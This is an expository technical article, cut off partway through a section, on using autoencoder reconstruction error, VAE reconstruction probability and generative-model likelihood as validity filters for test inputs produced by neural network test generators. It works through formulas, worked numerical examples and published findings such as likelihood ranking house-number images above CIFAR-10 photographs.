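# Reconstruction error and likelihood as validity filters for neural network test inputs

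## What a validity filter does in neural network testing

Neural network testing is the search for inputs on which a trained network gives a wrong answer. The simplest method is to hold back part of the labelled data during training and count the network's mistakes on it. But the held-back data come from the same source as the training data, and people have to label every item. Software engineers therefore also write test generators, which are programs that create new inputs intended to make the network fail. Guo, Tao and colleagues date the earliest work in the largest branch of this research to 2017 in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025).

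A test generator that can change an image freely will sometimes produce one that no person could identify. A validity filter scores each generated input and uses a threshold to accept or reject it before anyone counts it as a failure. In the best-studied filters, the score comes from a generative model, which is a network that has learned to produce data like the training set. The filter rejects an input if the model reconstructs it badly or assigns it a low probability.

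### Why a network answers anything

An ordinary program can reject an invalid input. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, give the example of a function that computes the square root of a positive number and raises an exception if called with a negative one. The requirement that the number be positive is a precondition, and a valid input for the function is one that meets it. A neural network has no such check. It does arithmetic on an array of numbers and runs on any array of the right shape, so an animal classifier given a photograph of a car still returns the name of an animal.

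Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, state the contrast formally. The specification of a program is a function $S: \mathbb{R}^n \to \mathbb{R}^m \cup \{e\}$, where $e$ is the error behaviour. Inputs in the valid set $V$ get a proper output and all others should yield $e$. In the code, the validity test, the working logic and the error branch are separate pieces. A network $N: \mathbb{R}^n \to \mathbb{R}^m$ usually has no counterpart of $e$ among its outputs, and largely the same neurons process valid and invalid inputs. What its developers want from training is

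$$\Pr\big(N(i) = S(i) \mid i \in V\big) \geq 1 - \epsilon,$$

or agreement with the specification on all but a small fraction $\epsilon$ of valid inputs. The formula places no requirement on an input outside $V$, so a strange output there violates nothing.

Nearly all possible inputs lie outside $V$. Images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 by 28 greyscale pixels with 256 possible levels each, which allows about $10^{1888}$ different images. Almost all of these look like television static. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, point out that nobody can specify the boundary between meaningful and meaningless images, and that a search in so large a space easily finds meaningless images that satisfy its criterion. They mention an image resembling noise that a classifier labels, with high confidence, as a cheetah. Finding such an image does little to show when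 the classifier will fail in use.

Invalid tests also waste developers' time, because developers have to check the reported failures by hand. Dola and colleagues worry that developers will give up on tools that mostly report failures on invalid inputs. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) adds that testing inputs the system will never receive leaves less time for testing those it will, so a long test run can miss real flaws and still inspire confidence.

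### From seed to reported failure

Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, define a failing test as an input $x$ for which the network's predicted label differs from the correct label, $O(x)$. The function $O$ is called the oracle, and the tester does not have it, since the network would be unnecessary if $O$ were easy to compute. Test generators work around this oracle problem by starting from a seed, an input with a known label, and changing it so little that the label should stay the same. They usually limit the distance from the seed, measured either by the largest change to any pixel or by the length of the change as a whole. A person chooses this limit by hand, and images within it are not guaranteed to keep the seed's label.

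Suppose a test generator starts from a seed image of a handwritten 5 that the network classifies correctly. The generator alters the image, runs the network on the result, and uses measurements from that run, such as the confidence in each class, to choose the next alteration. Eventually the network classifies the altered image as a 6. The image is now a failing candidate, because the prediction no longer matches the label 5 that the tool kept from the seed. Without a filter, the tool reports a failure. With a filter, the candidate first goes to a generative model that the tester has trained on the same data as the network. The filter compares the model's score for the image with a threshold, and the tool reports a failure only if the filter accepts the candidate. The score depends only on the image, so the filter doesn't check whether 6 was the right answer.

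Six test generators appear repeatedly in the research on filters. Several of them aim to raise neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a set level on at least one test.

- DeepXplore, by Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, changes a seed step by step so as to activate more neurons and make several networks built for the same task disagree, under constraints such as altering only the lighting or covering a patch.
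- DLFuzz, by Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, needs only one network: it adds perturbations too small to notice and counts any change in the predicted label as an error.
- DeepConcolic, by Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, runs the network on a concrete input, picks a coverage requirement that the run came close to meeting, and solves for a new input that meets it.
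- Sinvad, by Kang and colleagues, leaves the pixels alone and searches over the variables from which a generative model produces a whole image.
- Feature Perturbations, by Dunn and colleagues, adds small changes inside the early layers of an image-generating network, which alters things like the shape or position of the object.
- DeepJanus, by Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, converts a digit into vector curves, moves their control points, and looks for pairs of similar images of which the network gets one right and the other wrong.

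DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic change raw pixels directly, so they can easily produce unrealistic features, such as a background that no training image has. The other three work in a smaller space where most points produce something like a digit or an object. Their risk is instead that a small step in that space turns one digit into another.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

People often use "valid", "in-distribution", "realistic" and "label-preserving" interchangeably when they discuss generated tests. Here, an input is valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it a label from that domain. It is in-distribution if it could plausibly have been drawn from the distribution behind the training data. It is realistic if it could pass for a record of something real, and label-preserving if the seed's correct label is still correct for it. Four small examples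 show how these properties differ.

| Example | Valid | In-distribution | Realistic | Label-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph of a car, shown to an animal classifier | No | No | Yes | No animal label applies |
| A dog in garish false colours, made from a dog photograph | Yes | Probably not | No | Yes |
| An MNIST digit on a slightly grey background | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A 5 that has turned into a clean 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

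The dog example is adapted from Riccio and Tonella's 2022 study, which separates realism from validity. The picture can look odd and still be valid because people recognise the animal. The grey digit is out of distribution because every MNIST image has a black background, though a person reading it would hardly notice the difference.

The last row matters most for anyone reading a list of reported failures. The network correctly classifies the image as a 6, but the tool records a mistake because the seed was a 5. No validity filter can catch this, since nothing is wrong with the image. The DeepJanus paper used a 5 that had become indistinguishable from a 6 to illustrate an input with little or no place in the validity domain, but that input is valid under the definition the same two researchers published two years later.

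Studies with human judges also define validity differently. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) counts an image as valid if both of its assessors assign it some class from the domain, and measures label preservation separately. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), annotators saw each image with its source class and answered one question, "Is this image a valid example of this class?" A clear 6 generated from a 5 is valid under the first definition but not the second, so the two papers' validity rates measure different things.

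### Two definitions of validity

Dola and colleagues consider an input valid if it belongs to the data distribution that the training examples represent. For Riccio and Tonella, an input is valid if a person can confidently assign it a label. Ghobari and colleagues combine these definitions, and their own method applies validity to a pair of images, where the altered image is valid if it is a legitimate modification of the original. Their examples come from power-grid photographs taken in South Korea, to which their industrial partner adds Canadian snow. They reject a white-out in which even an expert could not see a fault. They also reject an image with snowflakes added in a nonsensical way, although Riccio and Tonella's definition might well accept it if an expert could still make out the equipment.

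Suppose a digit classifier misreads the digit on the grey background. This is a fault under the human definition, since anyone can read the digit, but not under the distributional definition, since the classifier was not trained to handle such images. Which definition is more useful depends on where the images will come from. The failure is irrelevant if a scanner turns every background black before the network runs, but testing should catch it if people will photograph their own handwriting.

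Both definitions have weaknesses. Testers have only a sample from the true distribution, and the sample doesn't show where the distribution ends. Human judgments are expensive to collect and unreliable in some domains. For example, Pei and colleagues observe that even a security professional has trouble telling whether a file is malicious without running it. For image classifiers, the human definition seems closer to what testers usually want to know, but a model can estimate the distributional one without anyone looking at the images.

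### Autoencoders and the space they learn

The estimate usually comes from an autoencoder, a network with two parts. The encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the input from that list. Training adjusts both parts so that the output matches the input. The list is normally too short to copy everything, so the two parts must rely on regularities in the training data, such as the smooth strokes of digits and the black corners of the images. An input without those regularities tends to come back altered. The difference between an input and its reconstruction is the reconstruction error.

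A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes an input as a list of distributions, each with a mean and a variance, and the decoder works from a random draw from them. Training also adds a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as these distributions depart from a standard bell curve. Because of this penalty, a tester can usually get a plausible new image by decoding a point drawn at random from the bell curve. Sinvad searches the space of such points, called the latent space. Its VAE for MNIST uses 400 latent variables to represent an image of 784 pixels.

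Two VAE filters are the most common in the literature. SelfOracle, which Stocco and colleagues introduced in 2020 for self-driving cars, uses reconstruction error. DAIV (Distribution-Aware Input Validation), introduced by Dola and colleagues, uses reconstruction probability, which also accounts for the variance the decoder outputs for each pixel. Other generative models, such as PixelCNN++, compute the likelihood of an image directly.

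### The inference behind every filter

Whatever the score, the filter relies on the same chain of reasoning: a low score means that the input is out of distribution, and an input that is out of distribution is invalid. (For reconstruction error, where large values are bad, read "low" as "poor".)

Dola and colleagues justify the first step by saying that low density implies too few training examples near the input. That is reasonable if the generative model has learned the distribution well, but it learns only from the training set. Kang and colleagues caution that their own VAE was trained on a small sample of the plausible images and may map the rest badly. A 7 in unusual but genuine handwriting can come from the right distribution and still score poorly. The second step fails on the grey digit, however good the model is.

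Acceptance depends on the reverse inference, from a good score to a valid input, which is no safer. A decoder that has learned strokes and edges may accurately rebuild a meaningless arrangement of them. So a filter rejects some valid inputs and accepts some invalid ones. For some kinds of image, filter results differ greatly from human judgments of validity.

The usual measures of such errors are precision, recall and the F-measure. Suppose that a generator produces 100 failing candidates, that people judge 40 of them invalid, and that a filter rejects 50, including 30 of those 40. Precision is the share of the rejected inputs that really are invalid, 30 out of 50 or 0.60. Recall is the share of the invalid inputs that the filter rejects, 30 out of 40 or 0.75. The F-measure is their harmonic mean,

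$$F = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which here comes to 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers, so a filter cannot earn a high value by rejecting everything: that would give perfect recall, a precision of 0.40 and an F-measure of only 0.57.

These figures treat "invalid" as the class to detect. If "valid" is the class to detect, the same filter, with the same 20 inputs wrongly rejected and 10 wrongly accepted, has a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.67 and an F-measure of 0.73. Dola and colleagues count a discarded valid input as a false positive because they treat "invalid" as the class to detect, while Riccio and Tonella treat "valid" as that class and count the same input as a false negative.

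## Reconstruction error and reconstruction probability

An autoencoder returns a whole image, but a filter needs a single number to compare with its threshold. SelfOracle gets that number by subtracting the reconstruction from the input pixel by pixel, squaring the differences and averaging them. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, the preprint of the SelfOracle paper, write the score for an image $x$ and its reconstruction $x'$ as

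$$d(x,x') = \frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,c}\big(x_{c,i,j}-x'_{c,i,j}\big)^2,$$

where $W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the image and $C$ is the number of colour channels. Because of the squaring, one pixel that is off by 0.4 adds as much as four pixels that are off by 0.2. Position makes no difference, so an error in the corner of a digit image, which is black in every training example, costs the same as an error at the edge of a stroke.

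### What a VAE maximises

Reconstruction probability corrects for position, and it comes out of the way a VAE learns. Ideally, training would maximise $\log p(x)$, the log-probability that the model gives to each training image. That would require a sum over every possible setting of the latent variables $z$, which is intractable. Training therefore maximises a quantity that can never exceed $\log p(x)$:

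$$\log p(x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] \;-\; D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the distribution that the encoder outputs for $x$, $p(x|z)$ is the distribution over images that the decoder outputs for $z$, and $p(z)$ is the standard normal distribution. The expected log-probability is high when the decoder assigns high probability to the original image for codes drawn from $q(z|x)$. The Kullback–Leibler term penalizes $q(z|x)$ for differing from $p(z)$.

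An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, drop the penalty after training and use the expected log-probability alone as a score. A program can estimate it in four steps:

1. The encoder turns the input into a mean and a standard deviation for each latent variable.
2. The program draws $L$ codes at random from that distribution.
3. For each code, the decoder outputs a mean $\hat\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\hat\sigma_j$ for every pixel $j$.
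4. The program computes the log-density of the original pixels under those values, adds it up over the pixels and averages over the $L$ codes.

With a normal distribution for each pixel, the formula is

$$R(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{j}\left[-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi) - \log\hat\sigma_{j,l} - \frac{(x_j-\hat\mu_{j,l})^2}{2\hat\sigma_{j,l}^2}\right].$$

Averaging keeps one unusually good or bad draw from deciding the result. It also lets the spread of the codes affect the score, and An and Cho assume, but do not separately test, that anomalies will have more widely spread codes. Their text averages the logarithm of the density, as above, while their pseudocode averages the density itself. The two versions can rank inputs differently, because one very good draw dominates an average of densities, while one very bad draw dominates an average of logarithms.

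### One pixel, two standard deviations

If the decoder's mean for a pixel is off by 0.2, the squared error is 0.04 regardless of the standard deviation, but the log-density depends on both the error and the standard deviation.

| Decoder's standard deviation | Log-density if the mean were exactly right | Loss from the error of 0.2 | Log-density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.38 | 2.00 | −0.62 |
| 0.5 | −0.23 | 0.08 | −0.31 |

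With a standard deviation of 0.1, an error of 0.2 is two standard deviations and reduces the pixel's log-density by 2.00 from its maximum. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the same error reduces it by only 0.08. However, a decoder can't achieve high log-densities simply by giving every pixel a large standard deviation, because the maximum falls from 1.38 to −0.23 as the standard deviation rises from 0.1 to 0.5. For an error of 0.2, the log-density is highest at a standard deviation of 0.2, so training pushes each pixel's standard deviation towards the typical size of its error.

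In digit images, stroke edges vary from writer to writer, but the corners of the image do not. A VAE that has learned this will tolerate a thick stroke and penalise a grey corner heavily. This helps it catch the patches of noise that DeepXplore adds, but it also penalises a readable digit on a slightly grey background. If 600 background pixels are each off by 0.2 and the decoder's standard deviation there is 0.1, the image's log-density falls by 1,200. If the decoder used the same standard deviation everywhere, the log-density for each reconstruction would be a constant minus a multiple of its squared error, and reconstruction probability would add little to reconstruction error.

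An and Cho also claim that the score is more objective than reconstruction error, since "a 1% probability is always a 1% for any data", and that it needs no model-specific threshold. This seems wrong for continuous pixels, because the decoder outputs a density, which can exceed 1. A perfectly rebuilt pixel with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a density of about 4, and 784 such pixels have a total log-density of about 1,085. Storing pixels on a scale of 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 lowers the log-density of every pixel by about 5.5 without changing the picture. A tester still has to find a threshold for each model. DAIV does so with a surrogate invalid set, and SelfOracle uses the spread of errors on familiar data.

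DAIV uses An and Cho's VAE, so its decoder outputs a distribution for each pixel. Riccio and Tonella describe DAIV's score as the negative of two losses, one depending on the reconstruction error and the other measuring the variance of the reconstruction. SelfOracle's decoder is deterministic and returns one image for each code, and SelfOracle's score gives every pixel equal weight. Stocco and colleagues assume that each pixel's error has its own variance, but only to model how the total error varies over normal driving.

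### Mean reconstruction similarity

Slightly dimming an image and scattering noise over it can produce the same squared error, although only the noise breaks up the shapes. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2004, is meant to reflect this difference. It compares two images window by window:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}.$$

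Within each window, $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the average brightnesses, $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ the variances, and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance, which is high if light and dark fall in the same places. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. The average over all windows is 1 for identical images.

Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, use SSIM in a score called mean reconstruction similarity. They pass an input through a reference VAE $V$ many times, with a fresh random code each time, and average the similarities:

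$$\mathrm{MRS}(x,V)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{SSIM}\big(V_i(x),x\big), \qquad N=100.$$

They used it to judge failing inputs that seven automatic tools found for a classifier of FashionMNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The median similarity was below 0.1 when the tools could choose any pixels, and the images looked like noise or meaningless blocks. When the tools had to choose from the outputs of a generative model, the median was above 0.6 and most images looked somewhat like clothes.

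So the score separates noise from clothing. It is less convincing among images that look roughly right, because the generated images tended to score higher than the median real test image. Since generated images are no more genuine than real ones, the score is probably higher for smooth, typical images, which a VAE reconstructs easily. Consistent with this, Toledo and colleagues also found that generative models with only one or two latent variables produced the highest similarities, which they attribute to a less diverse set of images.

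### Why a poor reconstruction should mean an unfamiliar input

All of these scores depend on the autoencoder having a low reconstruction error on inputs that resemble its training data and a high error on other inputs. If both conditions hold, some threshold on the error separates the two kinds of input.

Training reduces the reconstruction error on familiar inputs, which directly supports the claim that their error will be low. The claim that unfamiliar inputs will have high error lacks this support, because the training set contains none of them and the objective therefore doesn't penalise reconstructing them well. The usual argument for the second claim, that the code is too short to copy everything, supports it only indirectly.

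The argument sometimes holds. In simulated driving, Stocco and colleagues found that SelfOracle's error was low in sunshine, rose moderately in light rain and passed the threshold in heavy rain at night. In 72 simulations with injected darkness, rain or snow, it predicted 77% of crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions.

A small example shows where it goes wrong. Take training points in a plane that all lie on the horizontal axis, scattered around the origin with a standard deviation of 1. A linear autoencoder with one latent variable learns to keep the horizontal coordinate and throw away the vertical one:

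$$(x_1,x_2)\;\to\; z=x_1\;\to\;(z,0).$$

The autoencoder reconstructs the point $(0,1)$ as $(0,0)$, which gives a squared error of 1, summed over both coordinates. It reconstructs $(10,0)$ with zero error, although that point lies ten standard deviations from the centre of the training data. The error is zero because the autoencoder has learned which line the data lie on but not how far along it they extend.

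Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, revisit a general proof. Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard linear method of compression, projects a point onto a few directions, which form the columns of a matrix $V$ with $V^TV=I$. The reconstruction of a row vector $a$ is $aVV^T$. Any point of the form $a=cV^T$ satisfies

$$aVV^T = cV^TVV^T = cV^T = a,$$

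so its error is zero however large $c$ is. Starting at the outer edge of the projected training data and moving outwards, one can go as far from every training point as one likes without any error appearing. A fully trained linear autoencoder finds the same directions as PCA, so the proof covers it too.

### What the Kullback–Leibler term adds

Now suppose that a VAE uses the same mapping, and that its encoder gives each input a code with mean $m=x_1$ and standard deviation $s=0.1$. For one latent variable, the penalty is

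$$D_{KL}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(m^2+s^2-1-\log s^2\big).$$

It is 1.8 at the origin, 2.3 at $(1,0)$, a typical training point, and 51.8 at $(10,0)$. It is also 1.8 at $(0,1)$ because the encoder ignores the vertical coordinate.

The reconstruction term behaves in the opposite way. Codes for $(10,0)$ vary by about 0.1 around 10, so the reconstructed point is off by about 0.1, as it is for a training point. If the decoder's standard deviation is 0.1 everywhere, $(10,0)$ and the origin have the same reconstruction probability, while $(0,1)$ scores 50 lower. Subtracting the penalty, as the training objective does, puts both $(10,0)$ and $(0,1)$ 50 below the origin. Reconstruction probability omits this penalty, so it fails on this example in the same way as reconstruction error.

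*Interpreting Rate-Distortion of Variational Autoencoder and Using Model Uncertainty for Anomaly Detection* (2020) proposes scoring anomalies with only the encoder, as a simpler and more efficient alternative to reconstruction error. In the plane example, a score based only on the encoder's output would catch $(10,0)$ but miss $(0,1)$.

Even with both terms, the score can miss strange images. The reconstruction term is a sum over hundreds of pixels and can run into the hundreds or thousands, so a difference of 50 in the penalty may not be noticeable in the total. The penalty also works only if the encoder maps a strange input far from the centre of the latent space, and nothing in training requires it to.

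### Evidence from trained autoencoders

An and Cho tested whether the score could pick out a digit the model had never seen. They left one MNIST digit out of training and trained on most of the images of the other nine. They then measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random image of the missing digit gets a worse score than a random image of a familiar one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. With 0 or 2 missing, the VAE's AUC was about 0.92. With 1 missing, it was only 0.136, so an unseen 1 usually got a better score than the digits the VAE had trained on. An ordinary autoencoder had an AUC of 0.135 with 1 missing.

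Their explanation is that a 1 is a vertical stroke, and the VAE had learned vertical strokes from 4, 7 and 9. The missing 7 and 9 were also hard to detect, with scores of 0.596 and 0.545. Reconstruction probability averaged 0.73 over the ten digits, and the autoencoder's reconstruction error averaged 0.69. The new score may not account for all of the gain, because the two networks also differed in architecture and training.

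Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, trained autoencoders on one digit at a time. An autoencoder with 16 latent variables, trained only on zeros, reconstructed some other digits better than at least 48% of the test zeros. A reconstruction-error filter that accepted most zeros would also have to accept those digits.

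Longer codes can make reconstruction error a worse filter, because they let the autoencoder copy any input more closely. For autoencoders trained on the digit 2, the AUC fell from 0.900 with 4 latent variables to 0.738 with 32 and 0.652 with 798. The effect varies a great deal by digit. For autoencoders trained on the digit 1, the AUC stayed above 0.99 at every code size. A 1 leaves most of the image blank, so an autoencoder trained only on 1s learns little that it can use to reconstruct other digits.

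Bouman and Heskes deliberately looked for the worst cases, images unlike the training data that an autoencoder still reconstructs well. They trained a convolutional autoencoder with only two latent variables on the digits 4, 5 and 7, then decoded points from across the latent space and measured how well the autoencoder reconstructed the resulting images. One point outside the region of the training codes produced a shape that had some features of the digits but resembled none of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the smallest error on any training image was 8.47. With the digits 0 and 1, they found a blend of the two at the border between the classes with an error of 0.022, while the smallest training error was 1.61.

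They attribute the behaviour outside the data to the activation function. Most modern networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Far enough from the data, no more units switch on or off, so the network becomes linear there and can behave as in the line example. Networks with sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, mostly avoid this, but in a two-dimensional test they still reconstructed points between two clusters too well.

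The failures appeared only in some runs, depending on the random starting weights and the choice of digits. Some low-error regions vanished after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. Bouman and Heskes also tested plain autoencoders, so their MNIST numbers may not apply directly to DAIV. One low-error region with few training codes contained a 1 drawn on an unusual diagonal. A validity filter should accept that image, so it is useful for an autoencoder to reconstruct some inputs unlike its training data.

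Still, the bad cases were decoded from points in a latent space, and Sinvad searches such a space for failures. An autoencoder filter may be weakest against test generators like Sinvad, because their images already come from a decoder.

### Proposed repairs

Denouden and colleagues add a distance in the latent space to the reconstruction error:

$$\text{novelty}(x)=\alpha\sqrt{(z-\hat\mu)^T\hat\Sigma^{-1}(z-\hat\mu)}+\beta\,\ell(x,x').$$

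Here $z$ is the input's code, $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the training codes, and $\ell$ is the reconstruction loss. The square root is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations the code is from the mean. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, set using only familiar data, put the two parts on a common scale. In the line example, the distance is 10 for $(10,0)$ and 0 for $(0,1)$, so the sum detects both points.

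On MNIST, the combined score raised the AUC for eight of the ten training digits, for example from 0.861 to 0.912 for 3. It barely changed the AUC for 1 and lowered it for 5, from 0.920 to 0.802. Each autoencoder was trained on a single digit, and the team left training on several classes for future work. But a test filter normally covers every class the network under test can recognise. With ten clusters of codes, the overall mean may lie in a gap between clusters, where the distance to the mean is smallest but the images may be blends of digits.

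Bouman and Heskes doubt that latent distances or densities are reliable in general, because some of their bad images had latent codes close to those of normal data. They also have reservations about several other fixes. Adding a memory module limits reconstruction outside the training data but severely weakens reconstruction overall. Training the autoencoder to remove noise added to normal images does well on benchmarks, but the method's developers didn't measure how much of the gain comes from reconstructing fewer anomalies well. At a minimum, Bouman and Heskes recommend searching a trained autoencoder for strange images with low reconstruction error before relying on it. A grid search is enough for two latent variables, but larger latent spaces would need an optimiser.

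The normalised autoencoder, which Yoon and colleagues proposed in 2021, goes directly at the missing penalty on unfamiliar inputs. It turns the reconstruction error into a probability density,

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,e^{-\ell(x,x')/T},$$

where $T$ is a scaling constant and $Z$ makes the density integrate to 1 over all possible inputs. Raising the density of the training data then means lowering it elsewhere, which forces the error up on inputs that the training set lacks. The linear autoencoder could not pass this test: its error is zero along an infinite line, so $Z$ would be infinite and no such density exists.

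## Likelihood under a generative model

The normalised autoencoder turns a reconstruction error into a probability density. Other generative models provide a density, or a bound on one, directly, and testers can use it to rank failures as well as to reject inputs. For some common datasets, however, likelihood ranks invalid images highest, even though it seems the natural score for the distributional definition of validity.

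### How a model assigns a probability to an image

Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues (2017), in *PixelCNN++*, predict an image pixel by pixel, each from the pixels above it and to its left. The probability of the whole image is the product

$$p(x)=\prod_i p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where each $x_i$ is one colour value between 0 and 255. For every value, the network outputs a mixture of bell-shaped logistic distributions with weights $\pi_k$, centres $\mu_k$ and widths $s_k$. The probability of $x_i$ is the part of the mixture that rounds to it:

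$$P(x_i)=\sum_{k}\pi_k\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{x_i+0.5-\mu_k}{s_k}\right)-\sigma\!\left(\frac{x_i-0.5-\mu_k}{s_k}\right)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. (The values 0 and 255 also get the tails.)

Suppose the mixture has a single component centred on 100 with a width of 2. The value 100 then has a probability of 0.124 and the value 110 a probability of 0.0034. Their negative log-probabilities, using $-\log_2$, are 3.0 and 8.2 bits. In a flat patch of sky, where the earlier pixels make the next one easy to predict, the width might shrink to 0.2, and a value at the centre would then have a negative log-probability of only 0.24 bits. The negative log-likelihood of the image is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of all its values.

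A VAE gives only a lower bound on $\log p(x)$, which it maximises in training. The gap between the bound and $\log p(x)$ depends on how closely the encoder's distribution matches the true distribution of codes for the image. This gap can differ between images, so a tester who ranks two images by the bound may get a different order than ranking by $\log p(x)$ would give.

A normalising flow is a network $f$ that also runs backwards. It maps each image to a code with as many numbers as the image has, and training pushes the codes towards a simple distribution $p_z$, usually a standard normal. The change-of-variables formula then gives the exact density:

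$$\log p(x)=\log p_z\big(f(x)\big)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The second term, the volume term, measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. Glow, a widely used flow, makes this term easy to compute by splitting its variables in two at each layer and using one half to calculate how to scale and shift the other.

Larger images have larger negative log-likelihoods, so researchers usually divide by the number of colour values $D$ and report bits per dimension, $-\log_2 p(x)/D$, where lower is better. A model that gave all 256 levels of each colour value the same probability would score 8. PixelCNN++ scored 2.92 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, each with $D = 32\times32\times3 = 3{,}072$.

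### House numbers under a model of photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST. They scored test images from those datasets and from two not used in training, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and MNIST. The table gives the average bits per dimension.

| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
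|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Test images from the same dataset | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Unfamiliar dataset | 2.389 (SVHN) | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| One constant shade | 0.589 (mid-grey) | 0.339 (black) |
| Random pixels | 15.773 | 8.686 |

Both models assigned higher likelihoods to the unfamiliar dataset than to their own training images. The gap between SVHN and the CIFAR-10 test images is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image. Histograms showed that the whole SVHN distribution was shifted towards higher likelihoods, so a few extreme images can't explain the average. A filter that rejects images below a minimum likelihood would accept SVHN's house numbers more readily than the photographs it was meant to accept, and a plain grey square more readily than either.

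Like Glow, a VAE and PixelCNN, the predecessor of PixelCNN++, assigned higher likelihood to the dataset they were not trained on in both pairs. A Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, also assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers in SVHN. Stopping the training early would not have helped, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training.

However, the effect runs in only one direction. A Glow model trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers, and one trained on MNIST gave clothing a lower likelihood than digits. Dola and colleagues therefore chose MNIST and SVHN for their experiments, to avoid a generative model that gives invalid inputs high densities and leaves no sensible place for a threshold.

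They used PixelCNN++ as an alternative to their VAE, with images of clothing as the surrogate invalid set for MNIST and CIFAR-10 photographs for SVHN. The MNIST filter wrongly rejected 0.14% of the digits and wrongly accepted 0.56% of the clothing. The SVHN filter wrongly rejected 2% of the house numbers and wrongly accepted 10.66% of the photographs, compared with 6.19% for the VAE. Likelihood therefore worked well on MNIST and somewhat less well on SVHN, but both tests used invalid images that are harder to predict than the training images, so neither shows how the filter would treat an image simpler than a digit. Success on these two datasets is also weak evidence of how well a filter would work for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

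### High density is not typicality

A standard Gaussian distribution in 784 dimensions, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, has the log-density

$$\log p(x)=-\tfrac{784}{2}\log 2\pi-\tfrac12\lVert x\rVert^2.$$

The density is highest at the origin. For a random sample, $\lVert x\rVert^2$ averages 784, so the log-density at the origin is about 392 nats (units of natural logarithm) higher than at a typical sample. Yet nearly all samples lie far from the origin, at a distance close to $\sqrt{784}=28$.

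The difference in volume explains this. Moving from a thin shell of radius 14 to one of radius 28 divides the density by about $10^{128}$ but multiplies the volume of the shell by about $10^{236}$. The probability of landing in a region is density times volume, so a sample is about $10^{108}$ times more likely to land in the outer shell.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) propose in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that something similar happens in image models. The typical set of a distribution contains the points whose negative log-density is close to the average, which is the entropy. Samples come from this set, which need not include the densest points. As evidence, they note that the CIFAR-10 model never generated anything like a house number and the FashionMNIST model never generated an all-black image, even though both kinds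 of image had very high likelihoods.

This is a good reason not to treat high density as proof of membership, but it doesn't explain why house numbers have high density. In the 2018 experiments, SVHN codes had slightly lower latent density than CIFAR-10 codes, whereas the Gaussian picture would suggest that they lie unusually close to the centre of Glow's latent space. The volume term more than offset this difference. When the team retrained Glow with a volume term that was the same for all images, SVHN still had the higher likelihood, so the volume term isn't the whole cause.

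### Why simple images score well

The constant grey square suggests a more specific cause. Suppose that a model fits a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$ to its training data, and that some unfamiliar data have the same mean but a smaller variance $\tau^2$. The unfamiliar data then have an average log-density that is higher by

$$\tfrac12\left(1-\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

nats per dimension. With $\tau=0$, the advantage is half a nat per dimension, or 392 nats over 784 dimensions, which is the lead of the origin in the Gaussian example.

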